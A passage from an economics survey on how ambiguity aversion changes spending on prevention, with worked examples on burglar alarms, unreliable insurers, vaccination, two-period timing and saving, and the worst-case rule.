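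In this example, ambiguity aversion has no effect on spending if the alarm can cut the risk of burglary by about 5.5 percentage points on the safe street and 6.5 on the dangerous one. If the alarm cuts the risk by any more on the dangerous street and less on the safe one, spending rises. The cost effect may therefore no longer decide the answer for a homeowner who thinks her alarm deters even slightly more burglars on the dangerous street. The propositions that predict less prevention still hold as stated, but the case for a large fall depends on effort working poorly in the bad scenarios.

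### Doubt about whether prevention works

So far, the homeowner has not known her baseline risk. She may instead know how common burglary is and doubt the alarm. Write the loss probability as

p(e,θ) = p₀ − θ·g(e)

where p₀ is the known baseline risk, g(e) rises with effort from g(0) = 0, and θ is the unknown effectiveness of each unit of g. A higher θ is now good news. Her expected utility and the marginal value of effort are

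U(e,θ) = u(w − e) − [p₀ − θ·g(e)]·Δ(e)

Uₑ(e,θ) = θ·[g′(e)·Δ(e) + g(e)·Δ′(e)] − u′(w − e) − p₀·Δ′(e)

U rises with θ as long as she spends something. Uₑ also rises with θ, because every term in its square brackets is positive or zero. g′ and Δ are positive, and Δ′ is positive if she is risk-averse and zero if she is risk-neutral. The marginal value of effort is therefore lowest in the scenarios where she is worst off. By the covariance rule, ambiguity aversion lowers effort.

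Unlike the cost effect, this result holds under risk neutrality. With linear utility, the bracket reduces to g′(e)·L, which is positive. If she is risk-averse, the cost effect reduces her spending further, because an ineffective alarm leaves the burglary more likely and makes the money spent on it harder to spare.

The direction of the effect also does not depend on expected utility being concave in effort. The spread of expected utilities across scenarios is proportional to g(e)·Δ(e), which grows with e. Any effort above e* gives a wider spread and an average that is no higher, so an ambiguity-averse person never prefers it to e*.

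This kind of ambiguity comes from the spending itself. If the homeowner buys nothing, she faces a known probability p₀, but each dollar she spends makes her outcome depend more on a quantity she does not know. Suppose p₀ is 20%, and she finds it equally plausible that the alarm does nothing or that, with enough spending, it can stop every burglar. With logarithmic utility and g(e) = 1 − exp(−e/5), she spends 4.5 if she is ambiguity-neutral and 2.7 if α = 10. As α grows further, her spending approaches zero.

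Courbage and Peter find the same direction for a yes-or-no choice, since doubt about a vaccine's efficacy always reduces take-up by ambiguity-averse people.

Without ambiguity aversion, doubt about effectiveness does not lower effort in this model, because only the average of θ matters. In other models, it can even raise effort. *Should we do more when we know less* (2021) identifies conditions, involving prudence and relative risk aversion, under which imperfect knowledge of how well a precaution works raises the best level of effort. Poor information alone therefore cannot explain a fall in spending.

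### Insurers that may not pay

Insurance that may not pay closely resembles an alarm that may fail. Peter and Ying study a buyer who knows her chance of a loss and the price of cover but doubts that her insurer will pay. The insurer may become insolvent, contest a claim in court, or rely on wording that she did not notice. She may have no loss, a loss that the insurer covers, or a loss that it does not. An uncovered loss leaves her worse off than if she had bought no policy, just as a homeowner is worse off if she buys an alarm and is burgled anyway.

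When nonpayment is more likely, an extra unit of cover is worth less to the buyer because she is less likely to collect on it. Paying for it also reduces her expected utility more, because she is more likely to suffer a loss without a payout, which is when the premium hurts most. Peter and Ying show that the marginal value of cover therefore falls as nonpayment becomes more likely, which is why an ambiguity-averse buyer buys less.

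Their second proof shows that demand keeps falling as ambiguity aversion rises. It relies on the marginal value of cover changing sign only once across the scenarios. A more ambiguity-averse buyer gives still more weight to the scenarios in which she already has too much cover. The same argument applies to p₀ − θ·g(e), because the marginal value of effort also rises steadily with θ. Effort on a doubtful alarm therefore also keeps falling as ambiguity aversion rises.

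This definite answer is surprising because greater risk aversion has no definite effect here. Neil Doherty and Harris Schlesinger showed in 1990 that when buyers know the chance of nonpayment, a more risk-averse buyer may want more cover or less. More cover narrows the gap in wealth between having no loss and having a loss that the insurer pays for, but widens the gap between a paid loss and an unpaid one. In their model, a greater risk of nonpayment also lowers the premium. Peter and Ying avoid this complication by holding the price fixed, on the grounds that insurers are unlikely to know how much their customers distrust them.

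Peter and Ying's result is about how much a person minds ambiguity, and a change in the amount of ambiguity may have a different effect. If the possible chances of nonpayment spread further apart around the same average, the policy becomes less reliable protection, so the buyer has a reason to buy less. But her expected utility also becomes more uncertain, and if she is ambiguity-prudent, she responds by buying more cover to raise it in the scenarios where the insurer is reliable. Peter and Ying rule out a net increase only by limiting the strength of ambiguity prudence. A regulator who removed all doubt about whether insurers pay would therefore raise demand among ambiguity-averse buyers, but removing only part of that doubt might raise or lower demand.

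The result also weakens when the buyer does not know her chance of a loss. This ambiguity makes her want more cover in case a loss is likely, but it also makes her fear paying for cover and then not being compensated. Peter and Ying find that greater ambiguity aversion then no longer has a definite effect on demand. A homeowner who is unsure both how likely a burglary is and how well an alarm would work is in a similar position.

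Doubts about reliability may not have the same effect on self-protection as on insurance, because the two often behave differently. The calculation with p₀ − θ·g(e) settles the question for one simple technology, but not for precautions whose effectiveness depends on the baseline risk or whose failure increases the loss.

### How firmly the conclusion holds

In the abstract of their 2011 working paper, Alary and colleagues wrote that ambiguity aversion "may decrease" the demand for self-protection. In the July 2012 revision and the 2013 journal article, they wrote that it "decreases" this demand under "a set of simple conditions". The Toulouse School of Economics page for the journal article still shows the older abstract.

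The firmer wording is correct only under three conditions. The ambiguity must concern a single outcome, that outcome must leave the person below the precautionary equivalent of the others, and effort must not lower the risk by more percentage points in the dangerous scenarios than in the safe ones. The result for self-insurance needs only the first condition and a weaker form of the second. Both hold whenever there are only two outcomes, which is why Alary and colleagues could write "always" of self-insurance in every version.

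Berger (2014), in *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention*, argues that the self-protection results cover only a "restricted, rather implausible" range of situations. He accepts effort that leaves the ambiguity unchanged, which he considers usual, but objects that the person pays for prevention and learns whether she has suffered the loss in the same period. The cost effect depends on this timing because it works through the value of money to someone who has just suffered the loss. If she pays years before the risk arises, a higher chance of loss later does not make today's dollar more valuable, and Berger finds that the fall in willingness to pay for an equal-points cut in the chance of loss disappears.

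## The case that it depends on which quantity is uncertain

In his survey, Peter traces the opposite conclusions of Snow's paper and the paper by Alary and colleagues to how they describe effort. Snow assumes that effort reduces both the loss probability and the uncertainty about it, whereas Alary and colleagues do not assume that the uncertainty falls. How ambiguity aversion affects spending on a particular precaution therefore depends on whether spending more narrows, widens or leaves unchanged the differences in expected utility between scenarios.

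### One precaution and three kinds of ignorance

A risk-neutral homeowner has wealth of 200 and could lose 100. If she knew everything, spending e on prevention would make her probability of loss 0.4·exp(−e/10), so spending 10 would cut it from 40% to about 15%. Now suppose she is unsure of one quantity and finds two scenarios equally plausible.

With a scaled baseline, she does not know how dangerous her street is, and the whole probability is multiplied by θ, which is 0.5 or 1.5:

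p(e,θ) = θ·0.4·exp(−e/10)

Uₑ(e,θ) = 4θ·exp(−e/10) − 1

With a shifted baseline, there is a part of the risk that her effort cannot touch. It adds θ to the probability, where θ is −0.05 or +0.05:

p(e,θ) = 0.4·exp(−e/10) + θ

Uₑ(e,θ) = 4·exp(−e/10) − 1

With doubtful effectiveness, she knows that the risk is 40% without effort, but effort achieves only a share θ of the promised reduction, either 0.4 or 1.0:

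p(e,θ) = 0.4·{1 − θ·[1 − exp(−e/10)]}

Uₑ(e,θ) = 4θ·exp(−e/10) − 1

In the shifted case, the marginal value of effort doesn't depend on θ. Every agent therefore chooses e = 10·ln 4 (about 13.9), where 4·exp(−e/10) = 1, regardless of her attitude toward ambiguity.

In the other two cases the marginal value is the same expression, 4θ·exp(−e/10) − 1, and setting its weighted average to zero gives

e = 10·ln(4θ̂), where θ̂ = E[θ·φ′(U)] / E[φ′(U)]

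An ambiguity-neutral agent uses the plain average of θ. An ambiguity-averse agent gives extra weight to the worse scenario, which raises θ̂ for the street, where a high θ means more danger, and lowers it for the alarm, where a high θ means better protection. With φ(U) = −exp(−0.05U), she gives the dangerous street a weight of 61%, so θ̂ rises from 1 to 1.11. She gives the weak alarm a weight of 67%, so θ̂ falls from 0.7 to 0.60. A worst-case agent uses θ = 1.5 for the street and θ = 0.4 for the alarm.

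| What she does not know | Loss probability with no effort | Loss probability at the benchmark | Ambiguity-neutral effort | Smooth model | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled baseline | 20% or 60% | 5% or 15% | 13.9 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| Shifted baseline | 35% or 45% | 5% or 15% | 13.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Doubtful effectiveness | 40% | 14% or 30% | 10.3 | 8.7 | 4.7 |

The top two rows have the same loss probabilities at the benchmark, 5% or 15%, and therefore the same expected utilities, so the homeowner is equally unsure in both cases. Ambiguity aversion raises her spending if the baseline is scaled, because the next unit of money narrows the gap in expected utility by 1. It doesn't change her spending if the baseline is shifted, because the next unit has no effect on the gap. If the alarm's effectiveness is in doubt, the next unit widens the gap by 0.86.

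### "Halves the risk" and "cuts it by ten points"

She is uncertain about the baseline risk in both the scaled and shifted cases. The sign of the effect therefore depends on both which quantity is uncertain and whether effort reduces that quantity by a proportion or by a fixed amount.

The earlier alarm costs 10 and halves the chance of a burglary. A second alarm costs the same but cuts the chance by ten percentage points. On a street where the chance is known to be 20%, both bring it down to 10%, so a buyer has no reason to prefer either. On a street where the chance is equally plausibly 10% or 30%, both still remove ten points on average, but the alarm that halves the risk leaves it at 5% or 15%, while the ten-point alarm leaves it at 0% or 20%.

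The ten-point alarm gives the risk-neutral homeowner expected utilities of 190 and 170, the same as without an alarm, so she is indifferent to it at any degree of ambiguity aversion. The alarm that halves the risk gives her 185 and 175, and with the same φ as above she would pay up to about 1.8 more than its price.

A trial in a single town could not distinguish these alarms, because the burglary rate would fall from 20% to 10% with either one. Distinguishing them requires results from places with different burglary rates. Whether ambiguity aversion is predicted to raise or lower spending therefore depends on how a precaution's effect varies with the underlying risk, which its buyers, and sometimes its makers, may not know.

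### How fast the ambiguity has to shrink

Risk aversion moves the dividing line. Write the loss probability as an average part plus a part that varies across scenarios:

p(e,θ) = p̄(e) + θ·δ(e)

Here θ averages zero, a higher θ is worse, and δ(e) measures how far apart the possible probabilities are at effort e. With Δ(e) again standing for the utility difference between avoiding and suffering the loss, the expected utilities are spread in proportion to δ(e)·Δ(e). At the benchmark e* the average marginal value of effort is zero, which leaves

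Uₑ(e*,θ) = −θ·[δ′(e*)·Δ(e*) + δ(e*)·Δ′(e*)]

If the bracket is negative, effort is worth most in the worst scenarios and ambiguity aversion raises it. This happens when

−δ′(e*)/δ(e*) > Δ′(e*)/Δ(e*)

The left side is the rate at which effort reduces the ambiguity, and the right side is the rate at which the loss becomes more painful as the person spends more. The right side is zero for a risk-neutral person. For exponential utility, it equals the coefficient of absolute risk aversion, the standard measure of how much someone dislikes a gamble of a given size.

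For logarithmic utility, wealth of 200 and a loss of 100, the right side is only about 0.7% per unit spent, while the ambiguity in the table's scaled case shrinks by 10% per unit. This threshold is so low that an alarm meets it by removing only slightly more points of risk on the dangerous street, as the earlier break-even between 5.5 and 6.5 points showed. Peter reports that he and Toquebeuf proved a condition of the same form in 2020, comparing how fast ambiguity decays with effort against risk aversion. They used Choquet expected utility, a rule under which the weights on events need not add up like probabilities, so the comparison does not depend on the smooth model.

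### Not knowing either the danger or the alarm

People are often unsure of both the baseline risk and how much prevention reduces it, and the two may be linked. For example, a gang that makes a street dangerous may also be better at disabling alarms. This link does not by itself make an ambiguity-averse person spend less on prevention, because the same percentage reduction in risk removes more percentage points when the baseline risk is higher.

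Suppose the baseline burglary risk is 20% on the safe street and 60% on the dangerous one, and the alarm can stop every burglar on the first but only 40% of them on the second. It can remove at most 20 points of risk on the safe street and 24 on the dangerous one. With the same exponential technology, a risk-neutral agent spends 7.9 in the benchmark and a worst-case agent spends 8.8. If the alarm can stop only 20% of burglars on the dangerous street, it removes at most 12 points there, and the risk-neutral agent spends 4.7 while the worst-case agent spends 1.8. Because the baseline risk is three times as high on the dangerous street, the alarm's percentage effectiveness must be less than a third as high there before ambiguity aversion lowers spending. Ambiguity aversion therefore still raises the effort of an agent who merely suspects that precautions work somewhat less well in bad conditions,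 provided that she is not very risk-averse.

If danger and effectiveness are independent, combining their ranges from the table gives four scenarios and benchmark spending of 10.3. The smooth agent spends less than 1% more than the benchmark, because the effects of her two doubts almost cancel, while the worst-case agent spends 8.8. The scenarios with low expected utility are no longer consistently those where effort is worth most. Alary and colleagues prove that ambiguity aversion moves effort in a clear direction if and only if that pattern holds. If even one pair of scenarios breaks it, ambiguity aversion moves effort the other way under some plausibility weights.

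### Vaccination

These doubts are easier to separate for a vaccine than for a burglar alarm, because people may be unsure about the injection or about the disease. *On the effect of uncertainty on personal vaccination decisions* (Courbage and Peter, 2021) models a free vaccine that lowers the probability of falling ill by a fixed number of percentage points. Instead of a price, the vaccine carries a risk of side effects, which occur independently of the illness.

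Oddly, even when probabilities are known, the model implies that someone who dislikes risks to her health and would rather not have two misfortunes at once gets vaccinated only if her risk of illness is below a threshold. This is because side effects are harder to bear on top of an illness, while the vaccine lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points however high the risk is. People with the opposite tastes get vaccinated only if their risk is above a threshold.

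In a hypothetical case, a woman's utility is the logarithm of her health, which is 100 if she is well and 50 if she is ill. A vaccine lowers her risk of illness by 5 percentage points but has a 50% chance of reducing her health by 5. She accepts it if her risk of illness is at most 38%. If doubt about side effects makes her act as though their chance were 60%, that threshold falls to 17%. If instead doubt about efficacy makes her act as though the vaccine lowered her risk by only 4 points, the threshold falls from 38% to 12%.

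Courbage and Peter prove that both of these doubts reduce take-up, both among people who dislike health risks and among people with the opposite tastes. In the first group, people at high risk of illness drop out, and in the second, people at low risk do.

Uncertainty about the chance of falling ill always lowers the threshold. In the example, if the woman acts as though her risk were 10 points higher than the official estimate, she accepts the vaccine only when the estimate is at most 28%. So fewer people like her get vaccinated, but more people with the opposite tastes do, because they accept it when the estimate is above their threshold. Uncertainty about the chance of a severe illness mostly encourages vaccination, but it discourages people who dislike health risks if side effects are likely enough.

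Courbage and Peter conclude that health authorities can safely resolve uncertainty about a vaccine, but that resolving uncertainty about a disease may discourage some people from getting vaccinated. Who is discouraged depends on their attitudes to health risk, and Courbage and Peter note that the evidence on these attitudes is mixed.

The conclusion about the disease depends heavily on the assumption that the vaccine lowers risk by a fixed number of percentage points. Trials report vaccine efficacy as the proportion of cases prevented. If the vaccine in the example halved the risk instead of removing 5 points, the woman would accept it whenever her risk was at least 7.7%. Fear that the disease was more common than estimated would then make her more willing to be vaccinated, as in Snow's case.

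Their decision rule also affects the results. The agent takes a weighted average of the worst and best cases in a range of probabilities around an official estimate. If the estimate for side effects is 1% and she trusts it 95%, the range runs from 0.95% to 5.95%. Even someone who weights the two ends equally acts as if the risk were 3.45%, so some of the fall in take-up comes from the lopsided range and would occur without any special dislike of ambiguity.

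For efficacy, the same construction gives a range of 19 to 24 points around an estimated reduction of 20, so the lopsidedness favours the vaccine. Doubt lowers the efficacy she acts on only if she puts more than 80% of the weight on the worst case. The claim that doubt about efficacy always reduces take-up therefore holds for people who follow the worst-case rule or come close to it, but not for mildly pessimistic people.

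### Unknown effectiveness without ambiguity aversion

Lu Li and Richard Peter, in *Should we do more when we know less*, studied how people who maximise expected utility respond to uncertainty about how well a precaution works, which they call technology risk. For example, a burglar alarm's effectiveness may depend on how the neighbourhood develops, and a sprinkler may fail in a fire. For self-protection, such as an alarm, only the average effect matters to these people, so if this uncertainty changes spending on alarms, the cause must be ambiguity aversion or some other departure from expected utility.

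Uncertainty about how well self-insurance works affects risk-averse people even if they are not ambiguity averse. A safe of uncertain strength leaves a loss of uncertain size, so the most a risk-averse person would pay for it is always less than for a safe of known strength. She may still choose to spend more on protection when its strength is uncertain. In a numerical example from a 2018 draft by Li and Peter, a person with wealth of 10 has a 10% chance of losing 6. When her protection becomes unreliable, her optimal level of protection rises from 7.19 to 7.83.

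Protection rises in this example for two reasons. A prudent person protects herself more when her wealth after a loss becomes uncertain, for the same reason she would save more. Extra protection also saves her the most money when the remaining loss is large, which is when she most needs it. If extra protection saves the most when the remaining loss is small, the two effects conflict, and whether protection rises or falls depends on how prudent she is.

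The draft uses Michael Hoy's classification of technologies, which matches the table above. Under "decreasing difference", effort achieves less when the technology is better, so the scenarios converge as in the scaled case. Under "constant difference" they stay equally far apart, and under "increasing difference" they diverge, as when the alarm itself is in doubt. Li and Peter remark that many economists would find constant or decreasing difference more plausible. If so, most real precautions narrow the gap between scenarios or leave it unchanged, and the large falls in spending at the bottom of the table are less common. Li and Peter offer no measurements to support this judgement, however, and unfamiliar precautions are the most likely exceptions.

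Their analysis of good news also applies to ambiguity, because an ambiguity-averse agent behaves as if she had received bad news about which scenario she is in. When the cost is money and the difference is constant or increasing, good news about the technology raises self-protection, so ambiguity aversion, which puts extra weight on bad scenarios, lowers it. When the difference is decreasing, the direction of the effect depends on the same comparison of rates as above.

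In one illustration, with exponential utility and proportional cuts, good news raises effort if risk aversion exceeds a certain limit. But someone that risk-averse would spend nothing, since spending each unit of money would lower her utility by more than the reduced risk would raise it. In this illustration, then, bad news raises effort among people who spend anything, which agrees with Snow.

### No one is more cautious across all precautions

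When people know the probabilities, the technology can affect which of two people spends more on self-protection, as well as by how much. *Self-Protection in the Expected-Utility-of-Wealth Model* (Sweeney and Beard, 1992) proves that, for a given wealth and size of loss, no person spends more than another under every technology in a broad class. As Peter describes it, the class contains every smooth relationship in which spending never raises the probability of loss.

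Yes-or-no purchases show that a more risk-averse person does not always buy more prevention. Suppose a risk-neutral person and a risk-averse person with logarithmic utility each have wealth of 200 and face a possible loss of 100. If both can eliminate a 10% risk for 12, the risk-averse person accepts, since she would pay up to 13.4, and the risk-neutral person refuses. If both can cut the risk from 65% to 35% for 28, the risk-neutral person accepts, because the expected saving is 30. The risk-averse person refuses, because she would still face a 35% chance of the loss, which would now leave her with 72 instead of 100.

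The theorem does not cover ambiguity-averse agents, but the three cases lead to the same conclusion for them. If two risk-neutral people have the same beliefs and only one is ambiguity-averse, the one who spends more on protection when the street's burglary risk is uncertain spends less when the alarm's effectiveness is uncertain. Neither is therefore more cautious in Sweeney and Beard's sense.

For narrower classes of prevention technology, effort either consistently rises or consistently falls as ambiguity aversion increases. Examples are Snow's case, in which effort cuts each possible loss probability by the same proportion, and alarms whose effectiveness is uncertain.

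Comparable results for risk aversion depend on whether the loss probability is below some threshold, which makes them harder to use than the results for ambiguity aversion. Peter objects that both the probability and the threshold depend on the preferences of the people being compared. The condition for ambiguity aversion depends mostly on the precaution. A locksmith who knew how well her alarms worked on quiet and dangerous streets could check it for risk-neutral customers without asking about their preferences, as long as she knew which streets they had in mind.

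## Whether the timing of the cost changes the answer

Berger points out that the one-period models of Snow and of Alary and colleagues do not fit every precaution, because people often act long before the risk arises. His example is a young man who takes up sport to lower his chance of heart disease in old age, making the effort decades before he learns whether he needed to.

### Paying before the risk arrives

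Let w₁ and w₂ be wealth in the first and second periods. Second-period expected utility in scenario θ is

U(e,θ) = p(e,θ)·u(w₂ − L) + [1 − p(e,θ)]·u(w₂)

Effort changes the probabilities here but neither of the wealth levels. The person chooses e to maximise

u(w₁ − e) + φ⁻¹( E[ φ(U(e,θ)) ] )

The function φ⁻¹ lets her add the second period's value to the utility of what she has left today. Berger takes this form from a 2009 paper in which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji extended their smooth model to choices over time.

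The utility difference between avoiding and suffering the loss, Δ = u(w₂) − u(w₂ − L), no longer grows with effort. An ambiguity-neutral person spends until u′(w₁ − e) equals Δ times the average fall in the loss probability. (Berger's text attributes this condition to the ambiguity-averse person, which is a slip.) For an ambiguity-averse person, the condition is

u′(w₁ − e) = M·(−p̂ₑ)·Δ, where M = E[φ′(U)] / φ′( φ⁻¹( E[φ(U)] ) )

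As before, p̂ₑ averages the effect of effort across scenarios, with extra weight on the bad ones. In the one-period condition, the distorted probability p̂ also appeared on the cost side. Here the cost is the utility of a dollar today, so ambiguity aversion affects only the benefit, through p̂ₑ and the multiplier M.

### The precautionary motive

M measures how much better off she feels when her expected utility rises by one unit in every scenario. It depends on her absolute ambiguity aversion, −φ″/φ′, which measures how much she minds a given spread of expected utilities. If this aversion falls as her prospects improve, M is above 1, because the one-unit rise also makes her mind the remaining ambiguity less. M equals 1 if absolute ambiguity aversion is constant, as with the exponential φ, and is below 1 if it increases.

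Berger proves the first case as follows. Decreasing absolute ambiguity aversion means that −φ′ is more concave than φ, so the certainty equivalent of the uncertain U is lower under −φ′ than under φ. Because φ′ is decreasing, E[φ′(U)] therefore exceeds φ′(φ⁻¹(E[φ(U)])), and M is above 1.

Berger calls this attitude ambiguity prudence, but it is stricter than the condition φ‴ > 0 that Bleichrodt and colleagues use. Osaki and Schlesinger (2014), in *Precautionary Saving and Ambiguity*, find the same multiplier in a model of saving and show why φ‴ > 0 is not enough. A quadratic φ has φ‴ = 0 and gives an M below 1, so a φ with φ‴ just above zero does too. The stricter condition is needed because the model uses φ⁻¹. If φ applied directly to each period's utility, φ‴ > 0 would be enough to make a prudent person save more. But in that version, a person with no prudence would also save against a risk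 whose probabilities she knew, which is why Osaki and Schlesinger regard the form with φ⁻¹ as cleaner.

Researchers have not settled how realistic decreasing ambiguity aversion is. Osaki and Schlesinger note that many other models of ambiguity imply constant aversion, while Gierlinger and Gollier argue that decreasing aversion should be the standard assumption, as it is for risk.

### Equal cuts no longer reduce spending

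If effort lowers the loss probability by the same number of percentage points in every scenario, as rewiring a house does, then p̂ₑ equals the plain average, and ambiguity aversion changes effort only through M. Decreasing ambiguity aversion raises effort, and constant ambiguity aversion leaves it unchanged. In the one-period model, ambiguity aversion lowers effort for any risk-averse person.

In the earlier one-period example, the homeowner's willingness to pay per unit of probability fell from about 126 to 115.5 as the chance of loss rose from 10% to 20%. If she has 200 in each period and pays in the first, she will pay 138.6 per unit at either chance of loss, and so will an ambiguity-averse person with the exponential φ.

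Berger's results for the choice of effort combine this multiplier with the effect of effort on ambiguity:

| Effect of effort on ambiguity | Decreasing ambiguity aversion | Constant | Increasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces it | More effort | More effort | Either |
| Leaves it unchanged | More effort | No change | Less effort |
| Increases it | Either | Less effort | Less effort |

As this table uses the term, effort reduces ambiguity only if it lowers the loss probability by more percentage points in more dangerous scenarios. Berger's working paper instead measures ambiguity by the variance of the loss probability across scenarios, which he concedes is not suitable in general. With three or more scenarios, effort can reduce the variance even if it works poorly in the most dangerous one.

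In a similar two-period model, Ji-Min Hong describes non-increasing ambiguity aversion as necessary for higher effort, but it is not necessary in Berger's model. Suppose the loss probability is θ·p(e) and φ(x) = −x², where x is expected utility measured from the no-loss outcome and so is never positive. This φ has increasing ambiguity aversion. Under the condition above, the person acts as if θ were the square root of the mean of θ², which is larger than the mean of θ, so she spends more than the benchmark.

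The conclusion about self-insurance is less firm with two periods. Berger proves that ambiguity aversion raises spending on a safe only for people whose ambiguity aversion does not increase.

### How strong the precautionary motive is

Of the three alarms described earlier, the first can lower the risk by at most 3 percentage points on the safe street and 9 on the dangerous one, the second by 6 on each, and the third by 9 on the safe street and 3 on the dangerous one. When payment is due a period ahead, an ambiguity-neutral homeowner spends 3.01 on any of them, while an ambiguity-averse homeowner with exponential φ and α = 10 spends 3.67 on the first, 3.01 on the second and 1.84 on the third.

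We can isolate the precautionary motive by using φ(x) = −x⁻⁵, where x is utility minus the utility of having 100. This makes her about as ambiguity-averse at these stakes as α = 10 does, but her ambiguity aversion falls as her prospects improve. She now spends 3.12 on the equal-cut alarm, 4% more than the benchmark.

The reason for spending this extra 4% is questionable. The equal-cut alarm has the same marginal benefit on either street, so spending 3.01 gives her the highest total of utility today and expected utility tomorrow whichever street she lives on. Spending 3.12 lowers that total in both scenarios. *Comparative risk aversion in two periods* (Huber, 2021) raises a similar objection to common models of risk over time, in which a person may choose an option that leaves her worse off in every state of the world. A defender of Berger's model could reply that utility today and utility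 tomorrow are not interchangeable if only tomorrow is ambiguous. Constant ambiguity aversion avoids the problem, but then ambiguity aversion has no effect on spending on the equal-cut alarm.

### Effort that raises ambiguity

Berger calls effort that increases ambiguity "more implausible" than effort that reduces it or leaves it unchanged. He gives examples from security, health and climate change in which prevention lowers both the average probability of loss and the range of possible values. He offers no measurements to support them.

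Spending on an alarm of doubtful effectiveness increases ambiguity, and paying early does not reverse the fall in effort. When she pays early for the alarm from the earlier example, which either does nothing or can stop every burglar, an ambiguity-neutral homeowner spends 5.0 instead of 4.5, and one with α = 10 spends 3.1 instead of 2.7. The φ with decreasing ambiguity aversion also gives 3.1, so the precautionary motive is far too weak to offset the doubt about the alarm.

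Ambiguity may also concern what happens after a loss, or when no loss occurs. Berger gives the example of someone who knows his chance of heart disease but not the success rate of the surgery that would treat it. Exercise is worth most to him if the surgery usually fails, which is also his worst scenario. He therefore exercises more if his ambiguity aversion is constant or decreasing.

If he is instead unsure how good his life will be without the disease, then in his worst scenario staying healthy gains him little. Constant or increasing ambiguity aversion then leads him to exercise less. So the effect still depends on which quantity is uncertain, even when the cost comes first.

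### Which timing fits which precaution

Hofmann and Peter (2016) observe in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* that the word "prevention" suggests that the spending comes before the risk. For a burglar alarm, the timing depends on how the homeowner pays. If she buys the alarm outright, she pays once and then faces fifteen years of possible burglaries. If she rents one for a monthly fee, each payment falls in the same month as the risk it reduces, so the one-period model fits better.

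In Courbage and Peter's vaccine model, fear that the disease is common deters some people because side effects and illness can occur in the same period. But a child vaccinated against a disease that appears in adulthood will usually have recovered from any side effects long before the disease could develop. If side effects and illness are separated in this way and the vaccine lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, neither its benefit nor the harm from its side effects depends on how common the disease is, so doubt about the baseline risk should not deter anyone.

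A town that builds a flood wall from its reserves pays years before most of the floods it will prevent. If it borrows instead, it will still owe repayments after a flood overtops the wall, when it can least afford them. The cost effect then returns, even though the town built the wall long before the flood. The cost effect depends on whether the spending leaves less money available when the loss occurs.

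### Saving brings the cost effect back

Berger's decision maker cannot move money between periods, but a homeowner with savings can. Suppose she also chooses an amount s to save at zero interest, and write Δ(s) = u(w₂ + s) − u(w₂ + s − L). Her best choices of saving and effort satisfy

u′(w₁ − e − s) = M·[ p̂·u′(w₂ + s − L) + (1 − p̂)·u′(w₂ + s) ]

u′(w₁ − e − s) = M·(−p̂ₑ)·Δ(s)

The left sides are the same, so the right sides must be equal, and M cancels:

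−p̂ₑ·Δ(s) = p̂·u′(w₂ + s − L) + (1 − p̂)·u′(w₂ + s)

This is the one-period condition with her savings added to her wealth, because each dollar she spends on the alarm leaves her with one dollar less in savings if a burglar comes. The precautionary motive affects how much she sets aside in total, but it no longer gives her a reason to choose the alarm over saving.

The table shows what she spends on the equal-cut alarm under each assumption, with the exponential φ.

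| When she pays | Ambiguity-neutral | α = 10 | Limit as α grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same period as the risk | 2.61 | 2.45 | 2.35 |
| One period earlier, without saving | 3.01 | 3.01 | 3.01 |
| One period earlier, with saving | 2.57 | 2.44 | 2.34 |

With α = 10, she also saves 16.1, compared with 12.3 for an ambiguity-neutral homeowner. This agrees with Osaki and Schlesinger, who find that ambiguity about future income makes a prudent person save more if their ambiguity aversion is constant or decreasing. The φ that raised her alarm spending to 3.12 now lowers it to 2.45, and her saving rises to 17.8.

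These figures do not prove that spending on equal cuts always falls when people can save, because ambiguity aversion changes the amount saved as well as p̂. With exponential utility, however, the amount saved cancels from the last condition, because a person's wealth does not affect how much they mind a given gamble. A higher p̂ then lowers effort for any φ, provided the ambiguity-neutral condition has only one solution.

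Research on risks with known probabilities points the same way. Mario Menegatti showed in 2009 that prudent people spend more on self-protection if they pay for it a period ahead, the opposite of the one-period result. Peter (2017), in *Optimal self-protection in two periods*, also let them save and found that prudence again goes with less self-protection. Hofmann and Peter found that saving similarly changes the effect of a more concave utility function. Without saving, greater concavity raises self-protection if and only if current consumption is large enough, but with saving, the condition is that the loss is unlikely enough, as in one-period models.

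Huber traces part of this disagreement to the way these models represent risk aversion. In the standard two-period model, a more concave u also makes a person prefer smoother consumption over time. When Huber holds the person's preferences over certain outcomes fixed, the one-period results return with or without saving. Changing φ does not alter those preferences, because φ⁻¹ cancels φ when nothing is uncertain, so this problem cannot explain why Berger's result differs from the one-period result.

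Saving can substitute strongly for self-protection. Heinzel and Peter (2022), in *Precautionary motives with multiple instruments*, calculate how people who know the probabilities they face respond when their future income becomes riskier. These people mostly save more, and can even spend less on self-protection. Heinzel and Peter warn that a researcher who looked only at self-protection might wrongly conclude that these people were imprudent.

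The argument from saving applies only to people who save or can borrow. A young worker who expects to earn more later may want to borrow against that income. If no one will lend to her, she saves nothing and the condition for saving no longer holds with equality, so Berger's condition alone determines her effort.

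## Whether the worst-case rule agrees with milder ambiguity aversion

Most theorems about prevention use the smooth model, but someone who worries about unknown odds may simply plan for the worst case. For a fixed set of scenarios, this worst-case rule is the limit of the smooth model as ambiguity aversion grows. If effort moves steadily in one direction as aversion grows, the two rules agree on the sign of the effect, and the effect is largest under the worst-case rule. Snow's proportional cuts and the alarm of uncertain effectiveness both meet this condition, and in those two cases of the earlier three-case example, the homeowner who plans for the worst case departs furthest from the benchmark.

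The two rules can disagree on whether ambiguity aversion raises or lowers her spending if she is unsure about both the street and the alarm. In the earlier example with four equally plausible combinations of street and alarm, her spending rises from the benchmark of 10.3 to about 10.5 as α increases from zero, returns to 10.3 when α is about 0.056, and then falls towards 8.8.

At the benchmark level of spending, another unit gains the homeowner 1.14 in the second-worst scenario, a dangerous street with a good alarm, which is the most it gains her in any scenario. In the worst scenario, a dangerous street with a weak alarm, it loses her 0.14. A mildly ambiguity-averse homeowner gives extra weight to both scenarios and spends more because of the gain with the good alarm. With strong aversion, she gives almost all the weight to the worst scenario and spends less.

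### Adding a scenario

The worst-case rule doesn't weight scenarios by their plausibility, so adding one remote scenario can change spending a great deal. In the table, the homeowner starts with the same two scenarios as before, then adds a third that she gives a plausibility of 1%. The smooth model again uses α = 0.05.

| Scenarios she considers | Ambiguity-neutral | Smooth model | Worst-case rule |
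|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline multiplied by 0.5 or 1.5 | 13.9 | 14.9 | 17.9 |
| The same, or by 2.5 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 23.0 |
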